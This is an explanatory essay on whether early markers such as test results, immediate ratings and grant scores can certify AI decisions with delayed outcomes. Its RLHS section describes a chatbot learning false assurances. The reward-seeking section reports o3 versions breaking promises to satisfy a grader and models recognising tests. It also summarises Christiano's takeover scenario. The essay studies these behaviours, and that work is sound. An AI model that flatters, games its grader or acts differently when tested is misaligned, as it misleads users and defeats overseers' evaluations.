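In early 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied whether software maintainers would accept AI-written code that passes a benchmark's tests. It asked four maintainers from three open-source projects to review 296 changes that AI systems had written for SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming problems. To measure how strict the reviewers were, METR mixed in 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already merged. The reviewers accepted 68% of those. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that maintainers would have rejected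 about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

The maintainers rejected changes for breaking code elsewhere in the project, for poor style, and for plain errors. They could not send a change back for correction, as they would a colleague's, so the gap may be smaller in practice. The AI systems dated from 2024 and 2025, and later ones are much better.

The coding company Cognition responded to the weakness of tests with FrontierCode, a benchmark that grades a code change on whether a maintainer would merge it. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each, according to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* says the grading combines tests hidden from the AI system with a maintainer's checklist that covers correct behaviour, damage to other features and the project's conventions. Cognition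 says its grading has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, an older benchmark. If SWE-Bench Pro passed 20 out of every 100 bad changes, FrontierCode would pass about four.

Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026. The following month Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for its model Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in Anthropic's comparison. The tasks are hard, so this doesn't mean maintainers would reject half of the model's everyday work. Cognition sells a coding agent, so it has an interest in how the industry measures such agents.

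A FrontierCode score is still a prediction of a maintainer's decision, because nobody merges the changes. The decision is itself an early signal, because maintainers approve a change after an hour's reading but want code that other people can understand and alter years later.

### Feeling faster and being faster

Companies often rely on developers' immediate impressions of whether an AI tool speeds them up. METR tested these impressions in the first half of 2025 with 16 experienced developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Most developers used Cursor, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude models of the time.

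Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. AI had actually increased their time by 19%, with a confidence interval from about 2% to 39%. Working with AI may have felt easier, or the developers may have forgotten some of the time they spent waiting for its answers and correcting them. The trial's data were not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

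METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. AI now appeared to shorten tasks by 18% for developers who had also taken part in the first trial (with an interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for new recruits. Both intervals included no effect.

By then, many developers would no longer work without AI, even for pay, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. Those were probably the tasks where AI helps most, so METR thought the true gain was larger than its estimate, and it announced in February 2026 that it would change the experiment's design. The slowdown measured in early 2025 therefore doesn't show how current tools affect developers' speed. The finding that developers misjudged their own speed may well still hold, since better tools don't make people better at timing themselves.

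### Ratings before and after the consequences

Developers use early signals to train AI systems as well as to judge finished ones. During training, any error in the signal builds up over many rounds. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for chatbots, people rate or compare answers, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. They nearly always do this right after reading the answers, before they have acted on them.

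Kaiqu Liang and colleagues at Princeton and other universities studied what this does in a 2025 paper on hindsight simulation, or RLHS. In one of their settings, a chatbot advises a customer in an online shop. Suppose the customer wants a television that can show 8K video, and no model in the shop can. With invented ratings out of five, the two possible answers might do as follows:

| Chatbot's answer | Rating straight after the answer | Rating after the purchase |
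|---|---|---|
| "Yes, this one can" | 5 | 1 |
| "None of these can" | 3 | 4 |

The chatbot learns to give the false assurance if it is trained on the first column, and to tell the truth if it is trained on the second. A customer who rates an answer at once bases the rating on a prediction of how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot's answer shapes that prediction. The chatbot can therefore raise its rating by helping the customer, or by making the customer more hopeful without improving the outcome.

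Waiting for real purchases would be slow, so Liang and colleagues simulate them:

1. The chatbot answers the customer's questions.
2. The customer decides what to buy, if anything.
3. A language model simulates what happens next, so that the customer finds out, for example, whether the television can show 8K video.
4. The customer rates the conversation in the light of that.
5. Training uses these later ratings in place of the immediate ones.

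Another language model played the customer during training. When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose over the course of training but the real value of their purchases fell. Both rose when it was trained on ratings given after the simulation. When people shopped with the finished chatbots, those who used the one trained on the later ratings made better purchases and regretted fewer of them. A later version of the paper reported similar results for restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

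Liang and colleagues also argue mathematically that the simulation can help even when it comes from the AI system's own predictions. When the customer rates a simulated consequence, the chatbot gains nothing by raising hopes, because the customer sees whether the simulated television has the feature.

That argument removes one source of error, but the simulation can still omit the consequence that matters. In the shop, including it was easy because the product data showed that the feature was missing, and the customer would notice on opening the box. If a chatbot advises someone to change careers, the simulator has to predict the next ten years of that person's life, and any consequence it leaves out will not affect the training. Its forecast is much like a surrogate index and would need the same kind of check against real long-run results. Liang and colleagues had no such results, and their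 settings didn't require any.

### Judging research before it is done

Feedback is slow in research too, because an idea's worth may not be clear until someone has spent months on it. Two studies from August 2026 give very different impressions of how well AI systems handle this delay.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic work on ten faults in small, openly available language models. The faults included deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Each fault had a measurement, so an agent could try a method, see the score and try something else.

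*TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, tested how often models agreed with experts on which of two safety research proposals was better, when the models had nothing to measure. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. That is about 55 pairs, while random guessing would match the experts on 46, give or take about five. The result is barely better than chance, especially as it is the highest of several models' scores. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 with three newer models, two scored near chance and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. These were among the strongest models available, so on this evidence, models' rapid improvement in mathematics and programming had not carried over to choosing between research plans.

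The contrast fits the idea that AI systems do best where feedback is quick, but the studies differ in other ways. Models had to produce new methods in one and give opinions in the other, and a model could be a good researcher while disagreeing with these experts. The experts' opinions are also only an early marker of a proposal's success, since an expert can be wrong about which proposal would have worked. With only 92 pairs, a fairly large real improvement from one model to another could go unnoticed.

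Success on the ten measurable faults also calls for some caution, because the best score among many attempts is partly luck, as it is in drug trials. If 100 useless methods each have a measurement error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of them will appear to help by about 2.5 points. Testing the winner again on fresh examples removes this inflation, but it doesn't show whether a model that flatters less on a test will also flatter less over months of conversation with the same person.

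### How long the studies waited

The delays in these studies are short compared with those for drugs or preschools.

| Evidence | Early signal | Later or fuller result | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Cancers found at screening | Interval cancers | Two years |
| Waymo's crash data | Injury crashes | Deaths | Years, and still waiting |
| METR's review of code | Passing tests | Maintainers' decisions | Minutes to hours |
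| METR's 2025 trial | Developers' sense of speed | Measured time | Hours |
| Hindsight simulation | Rating before a purchase | Rating after it | One simulated purchase |

MASAI has the longest completed follow-up of these studies, but its later result is also a surrogate. None of the studies followed an AI system's decisions to an outcome five or ten years later, such as a patient's survival or the upkeep of a large program.

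Waiting longer would not entirely fill the gap, because AI systems change faster than their results arrive. Gommers and colleagues reported interval cancers in January 2026, nearly five years after the software read its first mammograms in the trial. Developers replace most chatbots and coding systems within months. A ten-year study begun today would produce results for a system that nobody still used, and applying them to the current system would require the comparability assumption.

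## Whether early markers could certify AI decisions with delayed results

A research funder might let an AI system choose which projects to support over the next ten years. Most of the results, such as a treatment that works, would appear only after the money was spent. Certifying the system would mean declaring it good enough to choose without a person checking each grant. Nobody has followed such a system for a decade, so whether early markers could justify certification has to be inferred from drug trials, online experiments and short tests of AI models.

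CRANE, a funding network supported by the public funder UK Research and Innovation, has already tried something similar on a small scale. It used AI to reject half the applications to a cybersecurity call before anyone had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). Academics protested, and ten days later the network had promised to review every application again, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

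### What the early markers would be

The earliest marker is the score a grant application gets. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) had six openly available models score 2,267 applications to two UK research councils. The best model's rankings correlated at 0.26 with reviewers' average scores and at 0.17 with those of the panel members who made the final selection.

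Those figures are low, but reviewers also agreed only weakly with each other. The correlation between two reviewers was 0.24, compared with 0.19 between the model and a single reviewer. Panel members agreed more (0.38), perhaps partly because they had all read the same reviews. The models were also fairly small and were given only two sections of each application, so newer models given the full text would probably do better.

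Even a higher correlation with experts' opinions wouldn't show that the scores predict results, because those opinions are themselves a marker. Thelwall and colleagues point out that there is no gold standard for the quality of a proposal, and that judging proposals by their results would be unfair to sound ideas that failed through bad luck. This unfairness matters less when certifying a system, because luck should roughly even out over hundreds of grants.

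Other markers would become available as the projects went on. Those below are only examples, and nobody has validated them for grants chosen by AI.

| Time | Marker | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| At the award | Scores from reviewers or a model | Whether the idea works |
| Year 1 | Staff hired, milestones reached | Whether the milestones matter |
| Years 2 to 4 | Papers, citations, published data | Whether other teams can repeat the results |
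| Years 4 to 6 | Patents, further funding, early trials | Benefits that nobody can sell |

### What each assumption would require

Surrogacy would require the markers to capture every way the system's choices affect the outcome. Once the funder knew the papers, citations and patents, knowing whether the AI system or a human panel had chosen the projects should not help it predict the ten-year results. This condition would fail if, for example, the system favoured experienced teams that publish quickly and the panel spent more on training young scientists, whose best work comes later.

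Some effects of a funding system's decisions come through the projects it turns down. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, compare a proposal to study AI-driven news in a language with few speakers to one about a widely used English-language system. The English project already has data and preliminary results, so a panel could reasonably call it more feasible. But if panels keep choosing projects for their readiness, the smaller language will stay poorly studied because it was poorly studied before. Markers measured only on funded projects would not reveal that loss.

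Comparability would hold only if the markers still predicted results as they did in the past. A funder would have to estimate how markers relate to results from projects that began at least ten years ago, when people wrote nearly all the papers. If AI now makes papers easy to produce, a long list of them may no longer indicate much progress.

The old records also often can't show whether rejecting a project was a mistake, because many rejected projects never happen. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a related problem in hospitals. If software warns that a patient is at high risk, doctors intervene, and no emergency follows, they can't tell whether the warning was right.

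### What a marker and a clean record can show

Suppose 30 out of 100 proposals are truly good, and a marker passes 80% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones.

| Proposals | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Bad | 21 | 49 | 70 |
| All | 45 | 55 | 100 |

Only 24 of the 45 proposals that pass (53%) are good. That is much better than the 30% the funder would get by picking at random, so the marker is useful for drawing up a shortlist. But a certificate that is wrong almost half the time is of little use. For 90% of the passing proposals to be good, the marker could pass no more than about 4% of the bad ones.

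A second marker with the same accuracy would raise the share of good proposals to 75% if its errors were independent of the first marker's. Paper and citation counts would not meet that condition, because a fashionable but empty topic can produce plenty of both.

The funder could instead look at the system's record. If 60 of its decisions have reached their outcome and none has failed, the true failure rate p could still be fairly high. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have had a 5% chance:

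(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%.

Sixty successes therefore can't rule out a failure rate of about one in 20. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 decisions with known results and no failures. A system that made 30 large decisions a year would need ten years to make 300, and the last results would arrive ten years after that.

### Markers validated for one kind of decision

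One argument for certification is that some markers do work. Regulators accept LDL cholesterol and blood pressure as surrogate endpoints for particular kinds of drug. A funder could likewise validate markers for one class of decision at a time, such as renewing the grants of established laboratories.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) sets out when a company can decide on a change to an AI product from test results alone. For example, a company might rewrite the instructions for its customer-support chatbot, test the new version on sample questions and want to know whether customers would get more help. Under the paper's rule, the company adopts the change if the test result makes harm unlikely enough, drops it if the result makes a benefit unlikely enough, and otherwise runs a randomised experiment. It has to estimate those probabilities from past changes for which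 it has both the test result and the effect on customers. The new change must belong to the same class as those past changes, which Schultzberg calls the paper's strongest assumption.

In the paper's invented example, effects on the test explain 60% of the variation in effects on customers, which would be a good result for a cancer marker. A company that accepts a 5% chance of adopting a useless or harmful change could skip the experiment only if the test score rose by at least about 3.8 percentage points. By the paper's formula, about 7% of changes would meet that threshold, and roughly 90% would still need an experiment. When Schultzberg applied the rule to 183 real changes from the archive of the website Upworthy, the relationship was so weak that none of them qualified for adoption without an experiment.

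A funder would have much less to learn from. To certify a new way of choosing projects, it needs data on the long-run effects of past changes in how projects were chosen. Thousands of individual grants made under one policy don't provide that. Germany's test for drug markers would require 86 trials even at a correlation of 0.90, and few funders have changed their methods that often, let alone at random.

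### Backtests and models that already know the result

A quicker way to get decisions with known outcomes is to use old ones. The funder could give the system the applications from 2014, let it choose, and check how the chosen projects turned out. This backtest is fair only if the system has no information about those results, which may well be in its training data if it was trained on a large part of the internet.

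Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested the usual safeguards on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy, such as share prices at the end of a month. They scored accuracy on 1,340 of these, leaving out numbers that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. OpenAI's GPT-5 chose the right answer 76% of the time, compared with about 27% for guessing. Yet it marked only 38% of all its answers as known. It got 75% right among the facts from its training period that it marked as unknown.

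Telling GPT-5 to answer as if it were an earlier date cut the share of answers in which it claimed to already know the result from 39% to 1%, but hardly changed its accuracy. It would therefore have presented remembered results as forecasts. Developers' published training cutoffs were a better guide to which results a model might remember, and were generally conservative.

It is hard even to tell when a model's memory ends. Qian and colleagues found that the accuracy of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B fell to chance after mid-2021. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) applied a different measure of recall to company data and found a sharp drop only after December 2023. A funder relying on the first date would treat the next two and a half years of decisions as safe from recall, although the second test suggests the model may remember that period.

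Comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff doesn't reliably show whether it memorised the answers either. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) gave five leading models questions whose answers emerged only after their training had ended. Four still did better on the older of these questions, a pattern that auditors take as a sign of memorised answers. The models legitimately knew more about the world close to their cutoff, and Zhang and Stadie prove that backtest scores alone can't distinguish this knowledge from memorised answers.

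Even a faint memory of the outcome is enough to spoil the test. Suppose a forecast made without that memory gives a project a 40% chance of success, and the project succeeds. The squared error is 0.6² = 0.36. If a faint memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the squared error falls by three-quarters, to 0.3² = 0.09.

Zhang and Stadie argue that researchers can make backtests usable by adding a reference point. If they know exactly when a model's training ended, they can look for a sudden drop in accuracy at that date, since accuracy should decline gradually if there is no leakage. They can also compare the model with a similar one whose training ended before the test period. These methods showed signs of leakage in one of six leading models with a suspicious gap in their scores, and no significant leakage in the other five.

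This works for questions that take weeks or months to resolve, but it is harder for a ten-year grant. To test a system fairly on grants from 2014, the funder would need a model trained on nothing written since 2014. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes families of models with a separate cutoff for each year from 2000 to 2024, but the largest has 4 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models. Qian and colleagues tested even smaller models, which scored close to chance even on facts from before their cutoffs. Results from such models would show little about the one the funder wants to certify.

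The choice of old cases can also reveal their results. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that shuts down. Journalists then write less about the company, so researchers who draw test questions from later news will ask fewer questions about it. Similarly, a funder that backtests on projects with well-documented results will leave out many of the failures.

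Backtests are still useful for rejecting systems. If a system chooses badly among old projects even though it may have learned their outcomes in training, the funder has good reason not to trust it with new ones.

### Simulated results and inspected reasoning

Simulation avoids the problem of memory, because the results are new each time. A funder could check how the system responds to foreseeable trouble, such as a laboratory closing or inflation cutting the value of its grants. But as with the shopping chatbot, a simulation can leave out the consequence that matters. A simulated decade of research would contain only the discoveries and failures that its designers had thought of, so it couldn't show whether the system recognises a good new idea.

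Another approach, which Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of the research organisation Ought argued for in 2022, is to judge the system's reasoning instead of its results. People trust many plans because each step makes sense, even though nobody has seen how a similar plan turned out. An AI system could break a long task into short ones that a person can understand and check. When evaluating a grant, it might list earlier attempts, explain why they failed, estimate the cost of the new one and say which finding would justify stopping.

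Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that reviewers can check a step without waiting ten years for the outcome, and that a system trained on those checks has less incentive to manipulate how its results are measured. They concede that in image recognition and language, systems trained on results alone had overtaken those built from parts that people understood. A funder that insisted on checkable steps might therefore have to accept a weaker system.

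Sound reasoning can also lead to a wrong conclusion. Doctors had good reasons to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, and a panel checking their argument in 1985 would probably have approved it, because the panel would have shared their mistaken belief about the heart. Small errors also accumulate. If each of ten steps in an argument is right 98% of the time, and their errors are independent, all ten are right only 82% of the time.

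The reasons a system gives may also differ from the ones that determined its choice. This matters less for claims that reviewers can check themselves, since a correct cost estimate is correct whatever the system's motive for producing it. Checking the reasoning is therefore a good way to catch invented evidence and bad arithmetic, but it doesn't show whether the plan will work.

Nobody has validated human panels' scores against ten-year results either, and panel members often disagree, yet funders still give them authority. It is reasonable to require an AI system to do better than the panel, which a funder can test by comparing the two directly. Requiring near-certainty would be unfair when the panel's own accuracy is unknown.

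### When what is easy to measure takes over

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) gives a more general argument against relying on markers. Machine learning is very good at pursuing goals that people can measure quickly, because it can try many strategies and keep the ones that work. It helps less with goals that nobody can measure for years. A campaign can learn by trial and error what persuades someone to vote for a candidate, but not whether electing the candidate would create the society that voter wants.

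Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects people to notice bad measures and improve them for a while. Eventually, he thinks, the systems will become too complex for this, and people will rely on other automated systems, with their own measures, to make the corrections. In research funding, a system might begin by choosing projects that produce citations. If the funder then rewarded practical use, the system could favour small improvements that find customers quickly. Each new rule would leave out some other kind of valuable research.

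The argument is a prediction, and Christiano offers no data on how often it comes true. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether the scenario is likely enough to worry about, but doesn't call its objections decisive. People have also replaced bad markers successfully, as YouTube did when it stopped ranking videos purely by clicks. But YouTube could see within months whether users were coming back, while a funder that chose a bad marker might spend its whole ten-year budget before finding out.

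### Replaced models, new decisions and shared mistakes

By the time a grant's results arrive, the funder will have changed models many times since the one that chose it. Defenders of certification could reply that a certificate should cover the whole procedure, including the human checks and the rules for changing models. The funder could also run each new model on the old applications. If the new model would have made the same decision in 54 of the 60 finished cases, the clean record is still relevant to those 54. But it provides no evidence about the six decisions the new model would change, which is where any new fault would appear. As in any backtest, the new model's training data may also include the results of the old projects.

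Novel decisions are a problem because no earlier case shows how their markers relate to their outcomes. A funder could sensibly let the system renew ordinary grants while a human panel considered new fields, but it would give up much of what it might want from the system, and somebody would have to decide which applications are novel. A proposal that looks routine could depend on a method nobody has used before.

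A clean record is weaker evidence when decisions can share the same mistake. The calculation with 60 decisions assumed that each one could fail independently. If one model made all of them, a single false belief about battery chemistry, for example, could affect every energy project it funded. By a standard approximation, even a correlation of 0.1 between the decisions makes the 60 equivalent to about nine independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 5% to nearly 30%.

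Human reviewers disagree so much that their individual mistakes partly cancel out. A funder could try to get the same protection by having several models from different companies each allocate part of the money. This would help with faults specific to one model, but models trained on much the same scientific literature may all repeat its mistakes.

### Selecting a system on its marker

Using a marker to select a system can also make the marker less reliable. Once applicants know what scores well on the marker, they will write their proposals to suit it. In the earlier example, if the share of bad proposals that pass doubles to 60%, 42 bad proposals pass along with the same 24 good ones. The share of passing proposals that are good then falls from 53% to 36%.

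The AI system itself may learn to do the same. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of its training. They trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described an automated grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty, while the other reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise.

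| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's behaviour depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. If the grader rewards what the developers want, such a model behaves just like one that shares their aims. A funder could therefore see excellent early markers from a system that was pursuing the markers themselves, and the difference might show up only in results that nobody was grading yet.

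These versions had no safety training, and the study mostly covers coding, so the percentages are weak evidence of how a finished product would allocate grants. Developers can also use the method to look for the problem before release. But Højmark and colleagues found models that recognised such tests and chose what they inferred the testers wanted, which makes a reassuring result harder to interpret.

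### Decisions nobody can undo

A low average failure rate is not very reassuring when a failure can be permanent. Most bad grants waste money, but closing a research institute scatters people who may never work together again, and building a dam can flood a valley. If a system makes 100 irreversible decisions, each with an independent 1% chance of failure, it has a 63% chance of making at least one permanent mistake.

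Delegation can become hard to reverse. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano described a future in which people have handed most of their work to a vast number of AI systems. By then people have no other way to get the work done, and the systems are powerful enough to stop anyone who tries to reverse the change. A grant funder that replaced its reviewers with AI would face a much milder version of this problem, because after ten years it might have nobody left who could take over.

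Defenders of certification can answer that irreversible decisions should stay outside it. The funder could pay grants in yearly instalments and keep a working human panel. This is a good answer for research grants but a less convincing one for infrastructure, because a partly built bridge is of little use.

### Provisional authority

US accelerated approval is a compromise between trusting a marker and waiting for the outcome. The scheme below adapts it to the research funder. Its parts have precedents, but the combination is an inference that nobody has tested.

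| Part | What the funder would do | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional authority | Let the system allocate 10% of the budget, for one class of grant, in yearly instalments | Accelerated approval; the limits are inference |
| Follow-up begun beforehand | Define the ten-year outcome, reserve money to measure it and publish a forecast before the first grant | US law since 2022; the forecast comes from Kaltenboeck and colleagues |
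| Randomised holdouts | Send a random share of applications to the human panel, and fund a few of those the system rejects | Long experiments at online platforms; audits proposed by Schultzberg |
| Expiry unless confirmed | End the system's authority on a fixed date unless the evidence supports renewal | Inference; US drug approvals don't lapse automatically |

The holdouts are needed because a system that makes the decisions stops producing evidence about some of its mistakes. Schultzberg shows that once a company adopts changes on test results alone, it no longer measures their effect on customers, so the test could stop working without anyone noticing. Checking a random sample of those decisions restores the evidence. A funder could do the same by supporting, say, five of the 55 applications the system rejects each round, chosen at random. In the earlier example, 11% of the rejected proposals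 are good, so 50 such grants over ten rounds should include five or six good projects. If 15 turned out well, the system would be missing far more good projects than expected.

Thelwall and colleagues note that some funders already choose grants partly by lottery among proposals that pass a first review. Those funders wanted to save reviewers' time and reduce bias, but a lottery would also give them a fair comparison.

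### How the scheme would fare on the drug record

Drug companies have often finished their confirmatory trials late, and the funder's comparison would be slow even if the funder met every deadline. Suppose 50% of the grants the system picks and 40% of those the panel picks would eventually succeed. The funder would need about 385 grants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At 100 grants a year in total, it would need nearly eight years to award them and ten more to see the last results.

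Starting the follow-up early would prevent some of the delay, as it seems to have done for cancer drugs, but it can't make a ten-year outcome arrive sooner. Several funders could shorten the first eight years by pooling their grants, if they used the same system and measured the same outcome.

The comparison might also fail before it finished. Patients left the palbociclib trial, probably because they could get the drug elsewhere, and many software developers refused to work without AI even for pay. Applicants who believed one route gave them a better chance could object to random assignment, or withdraw and apply again. So the funder would have to make the holdout a condition of applying from the start.

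The drug approval system's other weakness is that it withdraws drugs late. Makena stayed on sale for twelve years, and the FDA had to act against its maker to remove it. Automatic expiry would end an AI system's authority if nobody produced the evidence. But a five-year limit would end before the ten-year results were available, so the funder would have to base any renewal on another marker, while an eighteen-year limit could let a bad system keep its share of the budget until then.

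The inequality used earlier for drugs, p × b × T > (1 − p) × h × D, suggests that the long delay is a weaker argument against provisional authority than it seems, because it prolongs the wait for a good system as well as the use of a bad one. For a typical cancer drug, the marker saves about one year (T), and an ineffective drug might stay on the market for four (D). If half the drugs work, the yearly benefit of a good one must be four times the yearly harm of a bad one to break even. For the funder, waiting for proof would take as long as a bad system would stay in use, so at the same odds the benefit only has to equal the harm.

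That result depends on p, the share of such systems that really do better than a panel, which nobody knows. Limiting the system to 10% of the budget keeps the loss from a wrong guess small enough to absorb, but it doesn't change whether the gamble is a good one. The calculation also assumes that the funder can recover from the harm, so it doesn't apply to irreversible decisions.

An interim renewal at five years is reasonable if everyone treats it as provisional. The history of drug approval suggests they might not, since the FDA has often accepted a second marker as final confirmation. The funder could guard against this by stating before the first grant that citations and patents can extend the AI system's authority for a few years but can't make it permanent or raise its share of the budget.
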